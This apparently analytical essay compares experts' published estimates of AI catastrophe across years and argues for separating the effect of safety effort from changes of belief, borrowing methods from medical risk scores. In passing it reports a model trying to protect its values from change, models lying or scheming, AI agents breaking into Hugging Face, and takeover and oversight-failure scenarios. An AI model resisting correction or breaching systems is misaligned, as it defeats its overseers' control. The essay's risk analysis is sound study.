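Familiarity with safety research could also raise estimates. Field found that among respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off AI systems that misbehave, compared with 41% of the rest. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were also less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, although the correlation was weak (−0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation). Field suggests that scepticism may come partly from not knowing the research, but worry might equally lead people to read it. In his own experiment,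 reading a short passage about AI risk barely changed anyone's views, which gives his suggestion little support.

If Field is right, though, growth in AI safety work affects survey estimates in two opposite ways. The work gives respondents a reason to lower their estimates, but more of them also learn from the accompanying papers, talks and news stories why people were worried. The median could therefore stay the same or rise in a year when safety work had made AI safer.

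## People who gave estimates in more than one year

Comparing one person's estimates from two dates avoids the change in respondents that makes the surveys hard to compare. People who revise an estimate may also say why, although Carlsmith didn't when he raised his from 5% to more than 10%. But the second estimate often covers a different event from the first, so a difference between the two numbers can look like a change of mind.

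| Person | Earlier estimate | Later estimate | Change in what the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | 2019: about 10% | 2023: 22% and 46% | From lost value to the chance of an AI takeover, or of any irreversible mistake |
| Rohin Shah | 2019–20: 10% without longtermists, 5% with them | 2025: plausible but unlikely | From a percentage to a verbal judgement, with a different "default" |
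| Toby Ord | 2020: 10% | 2024: hasn't moved far | None |
| Will MacAskill | 2020: 1% | 2025: 1–10% | From all existential risks this century to AI alone |
| Liam Robins | 2025: 2.76% | 2026: 17.42% | None, but he changed his method |

### Christiano in 2019 and 2023

In April 2023 Christiano published a list of probabilities because people often asked him for the chance of "a really bad outcome from AI" and the answer depended on what they meant. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces the list and turns it into diagrams.

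| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% |
| Those systems don't take over, but they build smarter ones and a takeover follows later | 7% |
| Most people die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war, during or soon after the arrival of powerful AI | 9% |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way during a period of very fast change | 15% |
| Total: humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI | 46% |

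He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete. His examples of the fourth outcome include a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments and "driving ourselves crazy". He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, so more than half of the 46% comes from futures in which AI never takes over. His 10% from 2019 covered only the failure to align AI, in a narrow sense, so the 22% is a much closer match for it than the 46%.

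Even those two figures measure different things, because the 10% was a loss of expected value and the 22% is a probability. If a takeover destroys a fraction *f* of the future's value on average, then:

expected loss from takeover = 22% × f

With *f* at 45%, the expected loss is 10%, the same as in 2019. If a takeover destroys everything of value, the loss is 22%, more than double the 2019 estimate. Christiano didn't give a value for *f*. He thought most people would die in only about half of takeovers, mainly because AI systems might care about humans a little, but he also expected a world run by systems that didn't care much about us to be pretty bad. His view of the risk probably got worse, but by much less than comparing 10% with 46% suggests.

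When a reader asked whether the numbers accounted for efforts to prevent a takeover, Christiano replied that they were all-things-considered estimates that assumed people would do their best. He put the chance that human-built systems would take over at 15%, or about 50% if nobody made any effort to avoid it. If that neglect continued indefinitely, he thought an eventual takeover was perhaps 80–90% likely.

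He doubted that "no effort" was a coherent scenario. A company that makes its AI reliable because customers want a good product also makes a takeover less likely, and it is hard to say where voluntary caution ends and policy begins. His 50% can't be compared with the 10% from 2019 either, because the earlier figure excluded, at most, the work longtermists would do, while the later one excludes everyone's safety work. Someone who labelled both "without safety work" would report a fivefold rise, much of which could come from the different baseline.

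Another reader asked Christiano how much more pessimistic he would become if every alignment researcher quit the next day. He answered that his predictions had little to do with any alignment research then under way. His uncertainty was mostly about how hard the problem was, for example whether a model trained to answer easy questions honestly would also answer hard ones honestly. The growth of the safety field between 2019 and 2023 therefore can't have lowered his estimate by much, even though he was counting on a lot of effort from companies and governments.

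Christiano warned that he might say 33% one day and 66% another without having learned anything. Aird quotes a similar warning from 2019, when Christiano called his 10% estimate "kind of a random number" and said he would give different numbers if asked again. The difference between his 10% and 22% estimates is proportionally about as large as the difference between 33% and 66%.

### Shah's default in 2025

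Shah now leads the AGI safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind. In an interview with Wiblin, recorded in December 2025, he called catastrophic misalignment plausible enough to justify a great deal of work, but said that no argument he had seen was strong enough to make him expect it by default. He gave no percentage in the interview. Not expecting something is compatible with any probability below 50%, so his estimate could have stayed at 10% since 2019 or risen to 30%.

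In 2019, Shah used "by default" to mean a scenario in which longtermists stopped working. Wiblin later uses a different default when he contrasts Shah's view with the belief that AI systems will probably end up with catastrophically different goals unless there is "a massive effort". Without that massive effort, ordinary safety work seems to continue, including the work of Shah's own team.

Shah's reasons have changed less than the wording. He still expects to see most problems coming and to have time to work on them, and he thinks researchers can already make progress on supervising systems more capable than people. He has also had six more years of evidence. Developers train models on tasks that last a week at most, and he thinks this is more likely to teach the models to seek quick rewards than to pursue ambitious plans over many years. He also thinks most published examples of models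 lying or scheming don't look much like a competent AI pursuing a large misaligned goal. In one Anthropic experiment, a model tried to protect its values from being changed, but he thinks Anthropic had arguably trained it to do that.

Wiblin argues that good behaviour from current models isn't strong evidence about superhuman ones. This seems right to me, and it limits how far six years of experience could lower anyone's estimate. The same argument applies to bad behaviour, so a worrying experiment on a current model shouldn't raise the estimate enormously.

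The more surprising change is in what Shah expects from society. In 2019 he was relatively hopeful that society could coordinate to handle dangers other than misalignment. By 2025 he expected technical safety research largely to keep up even if AI greatly accelerated AI development, because the two are similar enough for the same AI systems to do both. He didn't expect governance to keep up, because it needs different skills and he doubted that the people who work on it would want to hand much of it to AI.

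Shah could therefore have kept the same estimate for misalignment while becoming more worried about AI catastrophe overall. His 2019 and 2020 figures covered only systems working against humans, and the interview includes no number for the other dangers.

He also gave an example that makes "the same safety effort" hard to define. Two or three years before the interview, many people wanted to train models on more writing about alignment so that the models would be better at helping with alignment research. Researchers would now rather filter such writing out, because they worry that it could teach a model to play a malicious AI, or expose it to details of the safeguards it would have to evade. A forecaster who held safety practices fixed at those of 2022 would count adding these documents as safety effort, while one who used the practices of 2025 would count removing them, even if both assumed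 the same number of researchers.

Head counts are also a weak measure of safety work at a company like Google DeepMind. Shah said his team already knew many ways to improve safety, and the difficulty was getting them into a product with perhaps a hundred other requirements, where any change could affect the others. If so, doubling the number of researchers would not come close to doubling the safety work that reaches users.

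### Ord's reassessment

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord reviewed four of the risks in his book. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, the risk from nuclear war had risen, and the risks from pandemics and AI had changed in no clear overall direction. He gave no new numbers because the old ones were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none of the risks had changed by that much.

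Ord's rounding could hide a fairly large change in AI risk. He gave 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, so he used some values between powers of ten. If his nearest alternatives to 1 in 10 were 1 in 30 and 1 in 3, then 1 in 10 could stand for anything between about 6% and 18%. The risk could have doubled within that range without changing the published figure.

Ord gave safety effort as one of his reasons. In the 16 months before the talk, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI safety, and two governments set up AI safety institutes. Ord called the shift in opinion amazing and counted better governance as good news. He weighed this against the race between the largest technology companies, which he feared would push laboratories into riskier releases and make it harder for them to stop.

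The third change he discussed was the shift from game-playing agents to language models, which had mixed effects. When he wrote the book, the leading systems were agents that learned to win games but learned nothing about human values. Language models aren't inherently agents, and their training text includes an enormous amount about what people value, so the challenge has moved from teaching systems about ethics to making ethics guide what they do. But language models also need so much computing power that the laboratories building them came to depend on large companies, which wanted products quickly.

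Ord's 10% already assumed that humanity would respond to the danger, so new institutes and declarations should lower it only if they exceeded his expectations. His surprise suggests they did. But we don't know how much he had expected, so we can't tell whether good news about governance and bad news about racing cancelled out, or whether neither changed his estimate much.

Covid gave Ord less encouraging evidence about how people respond to threats. He had written in the book that a clear and present danger would make humanity unite, but the unity lasted a few months before opinion split along national and political lines. Spending on defence against future pandemics was disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States. Ord didn't explicitly apply this to his AI estimate, but it seems relevant, since he had counted on warnings about AI that nobody could ignore. A near miss with AI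 may also prompt less action than he hoped.

Ord's account of climate change separates the effect of safety work from the effect of learning more about the problem. Emissions are now heading for the lower middle of the range scientists had considered, partly because people acted, and this reduced the risk. Scientists have also narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. This showed that the most extreme warming had always been less likely than people feared, but it didn't make the climate any safer. In the terms used for AI estimates, the lower emissions are a baseline shift and the narrower warming range is a belief change. Ord didn't say how much of the fall came from each.

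Nuclear risk, by contrast, rose, and safety effort shrank. The MacArthur Foundation had provided about 45% of the money for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, then withdrew from the field, and experts had to look for other careers. Ord listed this alongside Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the approaching end of the last arms control treaty between the United States and Russia. A forecaster who assumed in 2019 that nuclear safety effort would stay constant would have been too optimistic about the next five years.

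Ord's latest views suggest more time for safety work. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), recorded in early July, he said that AI systems improving themselves probably wouldn't set off an intelligence explosion (a very rapid, self-reinforcing rise in their abilities) and that AGI could easily be more than ten years away. In McAleese's model, a later arrival would lower the risk. But Ord was talking about timing, and he spoke before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face later that month, so his remarks shouldn't be read as a lower catastrophe estimate for late 2026.

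### MacAskill's narrower event

The philosopher Will MacAskill gave his first figure to Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house*. Aird records it as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe from any cause in the twenty-first century. In 2025, MacAskill gave an estimate of 1–10% for AI alone in a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and said it depended on the exact meaning.

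Christiano's later total covered more kinds of disaster than his earlier one, so comparing the two exaggerates the rise. MacAskill's later estimate covers only the risk from AI, so comparing it directly with his earlier estimate of 1% for the total risk may understate any rise. The total risk can't be lower than the risk from AI, so if he put the AI risk at 5% in 2025, his total had risen at least fivefold. If he meant the bottom of his range, he need not have changed his mind, provided that nearly all of the original 1% came from AI. The later figure also has no stated end date, so part of any rise could come from a longer period.

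The rise in his total could well be larger than the AI figures show. In a March 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he described looking for neglected dangers of very fast technological progress that might matter as much as an AI takeover. In his comment, he names one of these dangers, a group of humans using AI to seize power.

MacAskill also used a range of 1–40% in the comment to explain what he meant by a risk of AI takeover that was "high, but not extremely high". He attributed the broad picture to several people who were more worried than he was, so the range isn't a third personal estimate.

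His comment explains why he was less worried than some colleagues in 2025, but not why he was more worried than he had been in 2020. One reason is that he expected a milder intelligence explosion than some of them did. He thought that once AI did all AI research, a year might bring three to five years of progress at the current rate, rather than ten or more.

Buck Shlegeris, a Redwood Research researcher who discusses MacAskill's views in the same post, says MacAskill's low estimate doesn't depend on companies being careful. As Shlegeris understands him, MacAskill thinks AI companies are reckless given the stakes, but is more optimistic than others about what happens if people aren't very thoughtful or competent. If so, MacAskill's frozen-effort estimate should be fairly close to his all-things-considered one, and growth in safety effort gave him little reason to lower either. The two shouldn't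 be identical, though, because he favours doing many things that each help a bit.

### A change of method

Robins's estimate had the largest proportional rise of these cases, for reasons that had little to do with AI. In June 2025 he put it at 2.76%, in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2025). About a year later he replaced it with 17.42%, more than six times as high.

He first judges the claims that the argument for doom depends on, which gives his inside view, and then adjusts the result. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, he says that he now finds some of the claims more likely, but that most of the rise came from dropping an adjustment he now considers completely wrong. His inside view rose only from about 37.5% to 42.22%. The old adjustment would have reduced the new inside view to about 4%, slightly more than the 3.38% he now gives for the earlier calculation.

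If we apply the new views first, they account for less than one of the fourteen points, and the new method accounts for the rest. If we apply the new method first, it raises the old inside view to about 15%, leaving between two and three points for the new views. Either way, most of the rise comes from the method. Any effect of safety work during the year would have to be part of the small remainder, mixed with the effects of everything else Robins had learned about AI.

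A new method can lower an estimate just as easily, as Demski found in 2011 when he multiplied several conditions together.

### When a larger field isn't enough

Some pessimists have reason not to lower their estimates when the safety field grows. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. *Book Review* explains that the title omits some conditions, and that Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to die if anybody builds superintelligence with techniques and under conditions anything like today's. This is closer to a frozen-effort claim than to a forecast, because it leaves open how likely the world is to change those conditions. Someone who expects a worldwide ban could accept the claim and still have a low all-things-considered estimate.

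Pessimists of this kind don't have to believe that existing safety work is worthless. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* credits Joe Collman with the point that they think it "insufficient, not irrelevant". A reader who replied to Christiano in 2023 put the idea as a calculation. Write I for an inadequate response to the danger by governments, companies and everyone else, and suppose that an adequate response would prevent catastrophe. Then:

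P(C) = P(I) × P(C|I)

The reader put P(C|I) at 95% or more, so nearly all the changes in the overall estimate came from P(I). The response to Covid and the race between AI developers had made this reader more pessimistic, while some reactions to recent public warnings had made them slightly less so. Condition I can be met even if people do an enormous amount of safety work, if the problem requires more.

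Suppose safety needs a hundred times the effort of 2022, and anything less fails. The field grew from 400 to 1,100 full-time equivalents in three years by McAleese's count, or from 1% of the requirement to 2.75%. A forecaster who is sure of the requirement, and sure that no one will meet it, should give the same estimate in both years. Her unchanged estimate wouldn't mean that she had overlooked the growth or that AI had become more dangerous.

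MacAskill questions how anyone can be so confident that all the work people might do, including work with the help of advanced AI, will be too little, and that only a global moratorium would make a meaningful difference. A commenter replied by asking how anyone could be confident that such work would be enough to make a moratorium unnecessary.

MacAskill's question seems to me the harder one to answer for people with near-certain estimates. Suppose our forecaster thinks the necessary effort lies somewhere between the 2022 level and ten thousand times that level, with each factor of ten equally likely. Growth of 2.75 times then has about an 11% chance of being enough. If catastrophe is certain below the requirement and impossible above it, her estimate should fall from 100% to 89%. That is a large fall, given that the field would probably still be far too small. But the commenter is right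 that an 89% chance of catastrophe would hardly justify carrying on without a moratorium, and the benefit disappears if AI development raises the requirement as fast as the field grows.

### Survival stories

Of these people, only Robins gave probabilities for the same list of claims at both dates, so readers can see where his views changed. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, uses a shorter list that also makes clear where human responses enter the calculation. It describes four ways humanity could survive, and humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. One of its examples is an "alignment fan", who has more confidence in alignment than in any other route.

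| Survival story | Chance that it succeeds, if the earlier ones fail | Chance that it fails | Human response involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau: nobody can build extremely powerful AI | 10% | 90% | None |
| Cultural plateau: humanity bans research towards it | 20% | 80% | Laws, treaties and taboos |
| Alignment: such systems exist, but their goals don't lead them to destroy us | 50% | 50% | Alignment research, and perhaps how we treat AI systems |
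| Oversight: we reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | 40% | 60% | Monitoring and shutdown methods |

The chance of doom is the product of the four failures:

P(doom) = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 21.6%

The order matters because each probability assumes the earlier routes have failed. The 40% for oversight applies to a world where people have already failed to ban dangerous AI or align it, the systems are hostile, and governments may have responded badly to earlier warnings, so it isn't a judgement about monitoring in general.

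Cappelen and colleagues also describe a "cultural plateau fan", who gives the four routes probabilities of 5%, 30%, 20% and 10%, for a P(doom) of 47.88%. If there were no chance of a ban and the other probabilities stayed the same, the alignment fan's estimate would rise from 21.6% to 27%, and the cultural plateau fan's would rise from 47.88% to 68.4%. The cultural plateau fan is more pessimistic but also counts on governments for a much larger reduction, about 20 points instead of five.

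A revision would be easier to interpret if the person gave the same breakdown at both dates. Suppose the alignment fan later decides that nothing technical will stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, which raises her estimate from 21.6% to 24%. Better monitoring then leads her to increase the chance of successful oversight from 40% to 50%, which lowers her estimate to 20%. Her total has fallen by only 1.6 points, but the two breakdowns would show that she changed her mind about the technology and credits safety work with a four-point reduction.

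This still doesn't fully separate effort from difficulty. Her 50% for alignment reflects both the work she expects researchers to do and the chance that AI systems turn out harmless without it. To get a baseline, someone would have to ask her how likely alignment is to succeed with a fixed amount of research.

These totals aren't comparable to Ord's 10% either, because the calculation covers a few thousand years, over which small risks accumulate. A constant 1% risk per century adds up to about 26% over thirty centuries. Doom here includes extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to direct their own lives, but not an AI government that leaves them considerable personal freedom. Christiano's 22% would include such a government, because it counts any takeover.

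Progress on one route can also make another less likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety system that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Since the city survives, nobody bans further development, and ten years later a more powerful AI gets past the safeguards and destroys humanity. They think preventing an accident can have a hidden downside if the accident would have led to a ban, though they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen.

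On the alignment fan's figures, if better safeguards raise the chance of successful oversight from 40% to 50%, her estimate falls from 21.6% to 18%. If they also prevent accidents that would have frightened governments into acting, the chance of a ban would have to fall from 20% to 4% to cancel the whole gain. On these numbers, the safeguards would be worth having unless most of the chance of a ban depended on the accidents they prevent.

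## Putting old and new estimates on the same baseline

A breakdown like the alignment fan's would show how much of a revision came from safety work, but most people who have published a catastrophe estimate gave only one number. To compare these numbers across years, a reader has to work out what safety effort each person assumed, then convert the numbers to the same assumption. The conversion is rough, and for many old estimates it can give only a range.

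### A procedure

The estimates first have to cover the same event and time horizon, because adjusting for safety effort can't turn an estimate of extinction by 2100 into an estimate of an AI takeover at any time. After that, there are four steps.

1. Classify each estimate by its wording. A question about what will happen asks for an all-things-considered estimate, and a question that tells people to assume present effort asks for a frozen-effort one. If the wording doesn't settle the matter, keep both readings.
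2. Choose one type of estimate for the whole comparison. If the choice is frozen effort, choose a reference year too.
3. Convert the estimates of the other type, using a pair of figures in which one person judged the same risk with and without the extra effort. A pair from the person who made the estimate is best.
4. Where both readings survived the first step, carry both through and report a range.

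All-things-considered estimates are the easier choice in step 2. They need no reference year, because an estimate from 2008 and one from 2026 each include whatever safety effort the forecaster expected. A fixed-year series would show more about what safety work has achieved, but converting a 2008 frozen-effort estimate to 2026 effort requires judging how much the work added in between matters. No published pair of estimates covers those years.

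Readers tend to reduce the range in step 4 to a single number. Rowe and Beard say that policymakers and journalists often replace a range with its midpoint or one of its ends. They cite an estimate that put the yearly chance of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.001% to 7%. An upper end of 7% a year is a good reason to pay attention, but people may conclude from such a wide range that experts know too little for the risk to matter. With AI estimates, it helps to label each end of the range with the reading that produces it.

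Step 3 works best with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

odds = p / (1 − p)

*k* = odds with the expected effort / odds without it

all-things-considered odds = *k* × frozen-effort odds

If we assume that safety effort halves the risk, doubling an all-things-considered probability of 60% would give a frozen-effort probability of 120%, which is impossible. Doubling the odds instead avoids this problem, and for small risks it gives nearly the same answer as doubling the probability.

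Two pairs of estimates from earlier sections give values for *k*. Shah gave 10% without longtermists' future work and 5% with it, so *k* is about 0.47. Ord, in his interview with Wiblin and colleagues, put total existential risk at 1 in 3 under business as usual and 1 in 6 with the response he expected, so *k* is 0.40.

### The 2008 median

Sandberg and Bostrom reported a median estimate in 2008 of 5% for extinction by superintelligent AI before 2100. This estimate has to be carried forward under both readings, because its wording suggests an all-things-considered estimate, while Rowe and Beard's convention suggests a frozen-effort one.

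A probability of 5% corresponds to odds of 0.0526. If the 5% was a frozen-effort figure, multiplying the odds by Ord's 0.40 gives 0.021, or a probability of 2.1%. If it was an all-things-considered figure, dividing the odds by 0.40 gives 0.13, or a probability of 11.6%. Using Shah's pair instead gives probabilities of 2.4% and 10%, respectively.

| What the 2008 respondents meant by 5% | All-things-considered figure | Frozen-effort figure, 2008 effort |
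|---|---|---|
| The chance that it will happen | 5% | 10–12% |
| The chance if effort stays as it is | 2.1–2.4% | 5% |

The all-things-considered range for 2008, from the middle column, is 2–5%, while the frozen-effort range is 5–12%. The lowest and highest numbers in the table differ more than fivefold, but they are estimates of different quantities, so "2–12%" isn't the range for either.

The fivefold gap does matter when a reader compares two unlabelled numbers, because the same pair could mean that estimates had at least halved or more than doubled. Suppose a 2026 survey also produced a median of 5% and also left its baseline unstated. If the 2008 figure was all-things-considered and the new one is frozen-effort, the frozen-effort estimate has fallen from 10–12% to 5%. If it was the other way round, the all-things-considered estimate has risen from 2.1–2.4% to 5%.

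The 2008 survey also gave 19% for extinction from any cause. This figure needs no conversion because Ord gave both types of estimate for total risk. If the 19% was all-things-considered, it compares with his 1 in 6, and the estimate fell by about two points in twelve years. If it assumed frozen effort, it compares with his 1 in 3, a rise of about fourteen points. Part of any rise comes from Ord counting some catastrophes that people survive, and his frozen-effort figure assumes the effort of 2020. Even allowing for these differences, a reader can't tell whether the estimate of total risk rose or fell without knowing which type the conference-goers meant to give.

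### Why this doesn't correct the 2008 figure

Citing 2.1% or 11.6% as what the 2008 respondents believed would be a mistake. Ord's pair covers all existential risks together, and effort may be more or less effective against AI than against engineered pandemics. Shah's pair covers only AI systems that work against humans, and his "without" figure removes one group's future work instead of freezing everyone's. Both men also gave their estimates about twelve years later, when they knew of a safety field that hardly existed in 2008. A 2008 respondent who expected little to change would have had a *k* close to 1.

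The similarity of 0.40 and 0.47 is not very reassuring either, because both men guessed that effort would remove about half of the risk, and each *k* is that guess written as an odds ratio.

Later in the same conversation, Shah changed his guess to about 15% and 9%. That makes *k* 0.56, and the converted figures become 2.9% and 8.6%. In 2023, Christiano estimated 15% with people doing their best and about 50% with no effort at all. Those figures make *k* 0.18, which would turn an all-things-considered 5% into 23%. His "no effort" is much harsher than frozen effort, so the 23% doesn't belong in the table, but it shows how much the conversion depends on what the "without" figure leaves out.

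The conversion also assumes that safety work multiplies each respondent's odds of catastrophe by the same factor. If it does, converting the median gives the same result as converting each answer and then taking the median. The two results differ if the most worried respondents also had the least faith in safety work.

The underlying problem is that nobody has measured how much safety effort reduces the risk of catastrophe. Medicine has a very similar problem with risk scores, but people can measure the effect there.

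### Risk scores and statins

Doctors use risk scores to decide who should take statins, which lower cholesterol and so prevent heart attacks and strokes. *Treatment Drop-in* (Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia, 2021) points out that this use treats the score as the patient's risk without the drug. But the score comes from following patients for years, and many of them start taking statins during that time. If the statisticians ignore this, the score understates the risk of going untreated, and some people who need the drug won't get it.

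One remedy is to use patient data from before statins were common. *Challenges of developing a cardiovascular risk calculator for patients with rheumatoid arthritis* notes that designers of risk scores often do this deliberately, but other treatment has improved as well, so the old rates of disease may no longer apply. An estimate of AI risk from 2008 has the same problem. It is useful because very little safety work had been done by then, but people also knew much less about the AI systems they were worrying about.

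Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues (2025), in *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure*, tested an older and a newer cardiovascular risk score on 193,885 patients in California. None had taken statins in the two years before the study began in 2013. Over the next ten years, about half filled at least one statin prescription, and 6,528 had a heart attack or stroke or died of coronary heart disease.

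| Score and risk group | Average predicted risk | Observed without statins | Observed with statins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older score, 7.5–10% | about 8.6% | 8.3% | 3.0% |
| Older score, 10% or more | about 17% | 13.3% | 6.0% |
| Newer score, 7.5–10% | 8.6% | 13.5% | 6.1% |
| Newer score, 10% or more | about 12% | 17.5% | 9.3% |

In the 7.5–10% group, the older score was about right for people who never took statins and nearly three times too high for people who did. The newer score, which comes from more recent patients, was too low for the untreated and too high for the treated. It was close for the group as a whole, where the observed rate was 8.1%. The older score is roughly like an AI estimate that assumes a fixed, low level of safety effort, and the newer one is roughly like an all-things-considered estimate.

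The two scores also give different counts of high-risk patients. The newer one put 9,080 of these patients at a risk of 10% or more. The older one put roughly 40,000 there, judging by the number and rate of events in that group. Both scores describe the same people in the same year, but someone who compared only the scores might think that three quarters of the high-risk patients had become safer. Statins may not explain the whole difference, because the newer score also includes kidney function and leaves out race.

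The table doesn't give a reliable estimate of the drug's effect. The fall from 8.3% to 3.0% is a 64% reduction, whereas trials of statins find about 25%. The patients weren't assigned to the two groups at random, and a patient who had a heart attack in the first year, before anyone prescribed a statin, counted as untreated. Counting patients this way raises the untreated rate and lowers the treated rate, and it may also make the older score look more accurate for untreated people than it is. If real outcomes from nearly 200,000 patients can mislead by this much, a gap between two people's guesses about AI is very weak evidence of the effect of safety work.

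Xu, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction of Cardiovascular Disease Risk Accounting for Future Initiation of Statin Treatment*, did the medical version of step 3. They applied the 25% reduction in risk found in statin trials to the records of almost 1.7 million people in England, to calculate what each person's risk would be if they never started a statin. The average ten-year risk at age 65 rose from 17.3% to 18.5% for men and from 9.9% to 10.4% for women. The correction is small because the drug removes only a quarter of the risk and most people didn't take it. Like the conversion of the 2008 figure, it assumes that everyone benefits equally, but unlike that conversion, it uses a reduction measured in experiments.

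An old score can also be too high for reasons unrelated to the treatment. In *Validation of the pooled cohort risk score in an Asian population*, the share of patients on statins grew from 9.7% to 63.7% in ten years, and fewer patients fell ill than the older score had predicted. But patients' blood pressure and cholesterol also improved over the same period. *Estimation of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk Among Patients in the Veterans Affairs* found that the older score overestimated risk among American veterans too, but adding statin use to the calculation did not make it better at predicting who would fall ill. So even when a treatment has become much more common, it may explain only part of the gap between an old prediction and what happened.

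### Saying which risk a number describes

van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, argue that statisticians should decide which risk they want before they build a score. They illustrate the choice with 2,045 Dutch patients who started dialysis between 1997 and 2007. For a 50-year-old, these are the answers to three questions a patient might ask:

| Question | Ten-year risk | Closest AI estimate |
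|---|---|---|
| How likely is death if nobody receives a transplant? | 59–62% | Catastrophe at a fixed level of effort |
| How likely is death with transplants as available as in recent years? | about 43% | All-things-considered |
| How likely is death before a transplant? | about 34% | Catastrophe before some safety measure arrives |

All three numbers are correct, but a doctor who quoted one without saying what it measured could badly mislead the patient. The comparison with all-things-considered estimates is imperfect, because the 43% holds only if hospitals keep allocating transplants as they have, while an AI forecaster has to predict how the response will change.

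Few people seem to have asked AI forecasters the third kind of question. It might be easier to answer than a frozen-effort question, since a forecaster only has to think about the world as it will be until, for example, an international limit on AI development takes effect.

Medical researchers also often leave out the baseline. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 16 models that predict how long dialysis patients will live. For five models, the researchers stopped following patients at the transplant, which gives the risk of death without transplants, but they didn't explain this for any of the five. For three others, they counted deaths after a transplant, for another three they excluded transplant patients, and for the last five they didn't mention how they had handled transplants. Most AI catastrophe estimates likewise come with no explanation of how they account for safety work.

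A hospital can eventually find out that its score was wrong by seeing which patients die. It can also compare treated and untreated patients, and it can assign a treatment at random, which, as *From algorithms to action* explains, removes the hidden factors that influence both who gets treated and who recovers. AI forecasters can do none of this, because there is only one world, with one history of safety effort, and it has not had a catastrophe. If it still hasn't had one by 2100, that would fit the 2008 median of 5% and also any of the converted figures.

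### When effort responds to the danger

The procedure assumes a forecaster can hold safety effort fixed while estimating the risk. Rowe and Beard describe why this may be impossible. The chance of a catastrophe depends on what people do about it, and what they do depends on how likely they think it is. If they overestimate the risk, they will work harder to prevent it, which reduces it. On this view, a world in which AI becomes extremely dangerous and nobody does more about it is barely coherent, so a probability for it means little.

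Medicine has the same difficulty, because doctors treat the patients who seem most likely to fall ill. Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues (2017) simulated this in *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model*. In their main example, half of the patients received a treatment that halved their odds of a bad outcome, and those at higher risk were more likely to get it. A score that was accurate for untreated people then appeared to overestimate the risk, most of all for the patients at highest risk. Leaving out the treated patients didn't solve the problem, because those who remained were mostly at low risk to begin with.

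A forecaster can make the equivalent mistake when asked about the risk "if safety effort stays low". Suppose, using invented numbers, that she thinks there is a 50% chance that alignment is hard. If it is hard, she expects alarming incidents and puts the chance that safety effort becomes high at 90%. If it is easy, she puts that chance at 20%.

| | Alignment is hard | Alignment is easy |
|---|---|---|
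| Chance that effort becomes high | 90% | 20% |
| Risk of catastrophe if effort stays low | 60% | 4% |
| Risk of catastrophe if effort becomes high | 30% | 2% |

High effort halves the risk in both cases. But suppose she imagines learning in 2040 that effort had stayed low. She would conclude that there had been no alarming incidents, so alignment was probably easy, and would put the risk at about 10%. If she learned that effort was high, she would suspect a hard problem and put the risk at about 25%. Comparing these two estimates would make it look as though safety work more than doubled the risk.

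Suppose instead that effort stays low for an unrelated reason, such as a change in tax law that ruins the main donors. She learns nothing about alignment from this, so she should give the two columns equal weight when she averages them. She gets 32% for low effort and 16% for high effort.

Her all-things-considered estimate is about 18%. If the questioner doesn't say why effort stays low, she could reasonably give a frozen-effort estimate of either 10% or 32%, but only the 32% isolates the effect of effort.

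A question can vary danger and effort separately even though effort responds to danger, but it has to specify that something unrelated to the danger is holding effort constant. The 2020 survey of safety researchers did this, since its instructions were to assume that nothing else important differed. In hospitals, a prediction changes what the doctors do, and their actions then make the prediction wrong. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* recommends the same approach there, which is to predict what would happen under a stated course of treatment.

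The objection still applies somewhat over long periods, when holding effort constant may mean assuming that nobody reacts to a series of disasters. A forecaster could instead hold constant how readily people respond, for example by assuming that an incident as serious as the Hugging Face break-in always leads to about as much new safety work as it did in 2026. The transplant patient's 43% similarly holds constant how hospitals decide whom to treat, while the number of patients they treat can vary. The disadvantage is that effort could then grow a great deal in an estimate that readers think holds it constant.

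### Imagining the effort of 2014 in 2026

A fixed-year estimate for 2014 would be the most informative number for a long comparison, but probably no one in 2026 could give a sensible one. A forecaster would have to imagine that most of today's safety field didn't exist and decide how to treat methods that safety researchers have invented since 2014. Removing the training method that Christiano and others developed would also remove much of what made ChatGPT usable, which would change the danger as well as the protection.

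Statisticians call this a failure of positivity, the requirement that the data include some untreated patients of every kind. Van Geloven and colleagues give the example of a group in which every patient receives treatment within a year. There are then no data on how such patients would do untreated in the second year. They suggest that it may be necessary to predict over a shorter period.

The objection is right about 2014, but shorter steps are a reasonable answer to it. If each survey also asks for the risk at the previous survey's level of safety effort, nobody needs to imagine a twelve-year gap. A forecaster in 2028 could estimate the risk at 2028 effort and at 2026 effort, since she remembers both. In 2030 she could compare 2030 with 2028. Multiplying the resulting values of *k* would give a rough figure for the whole period.

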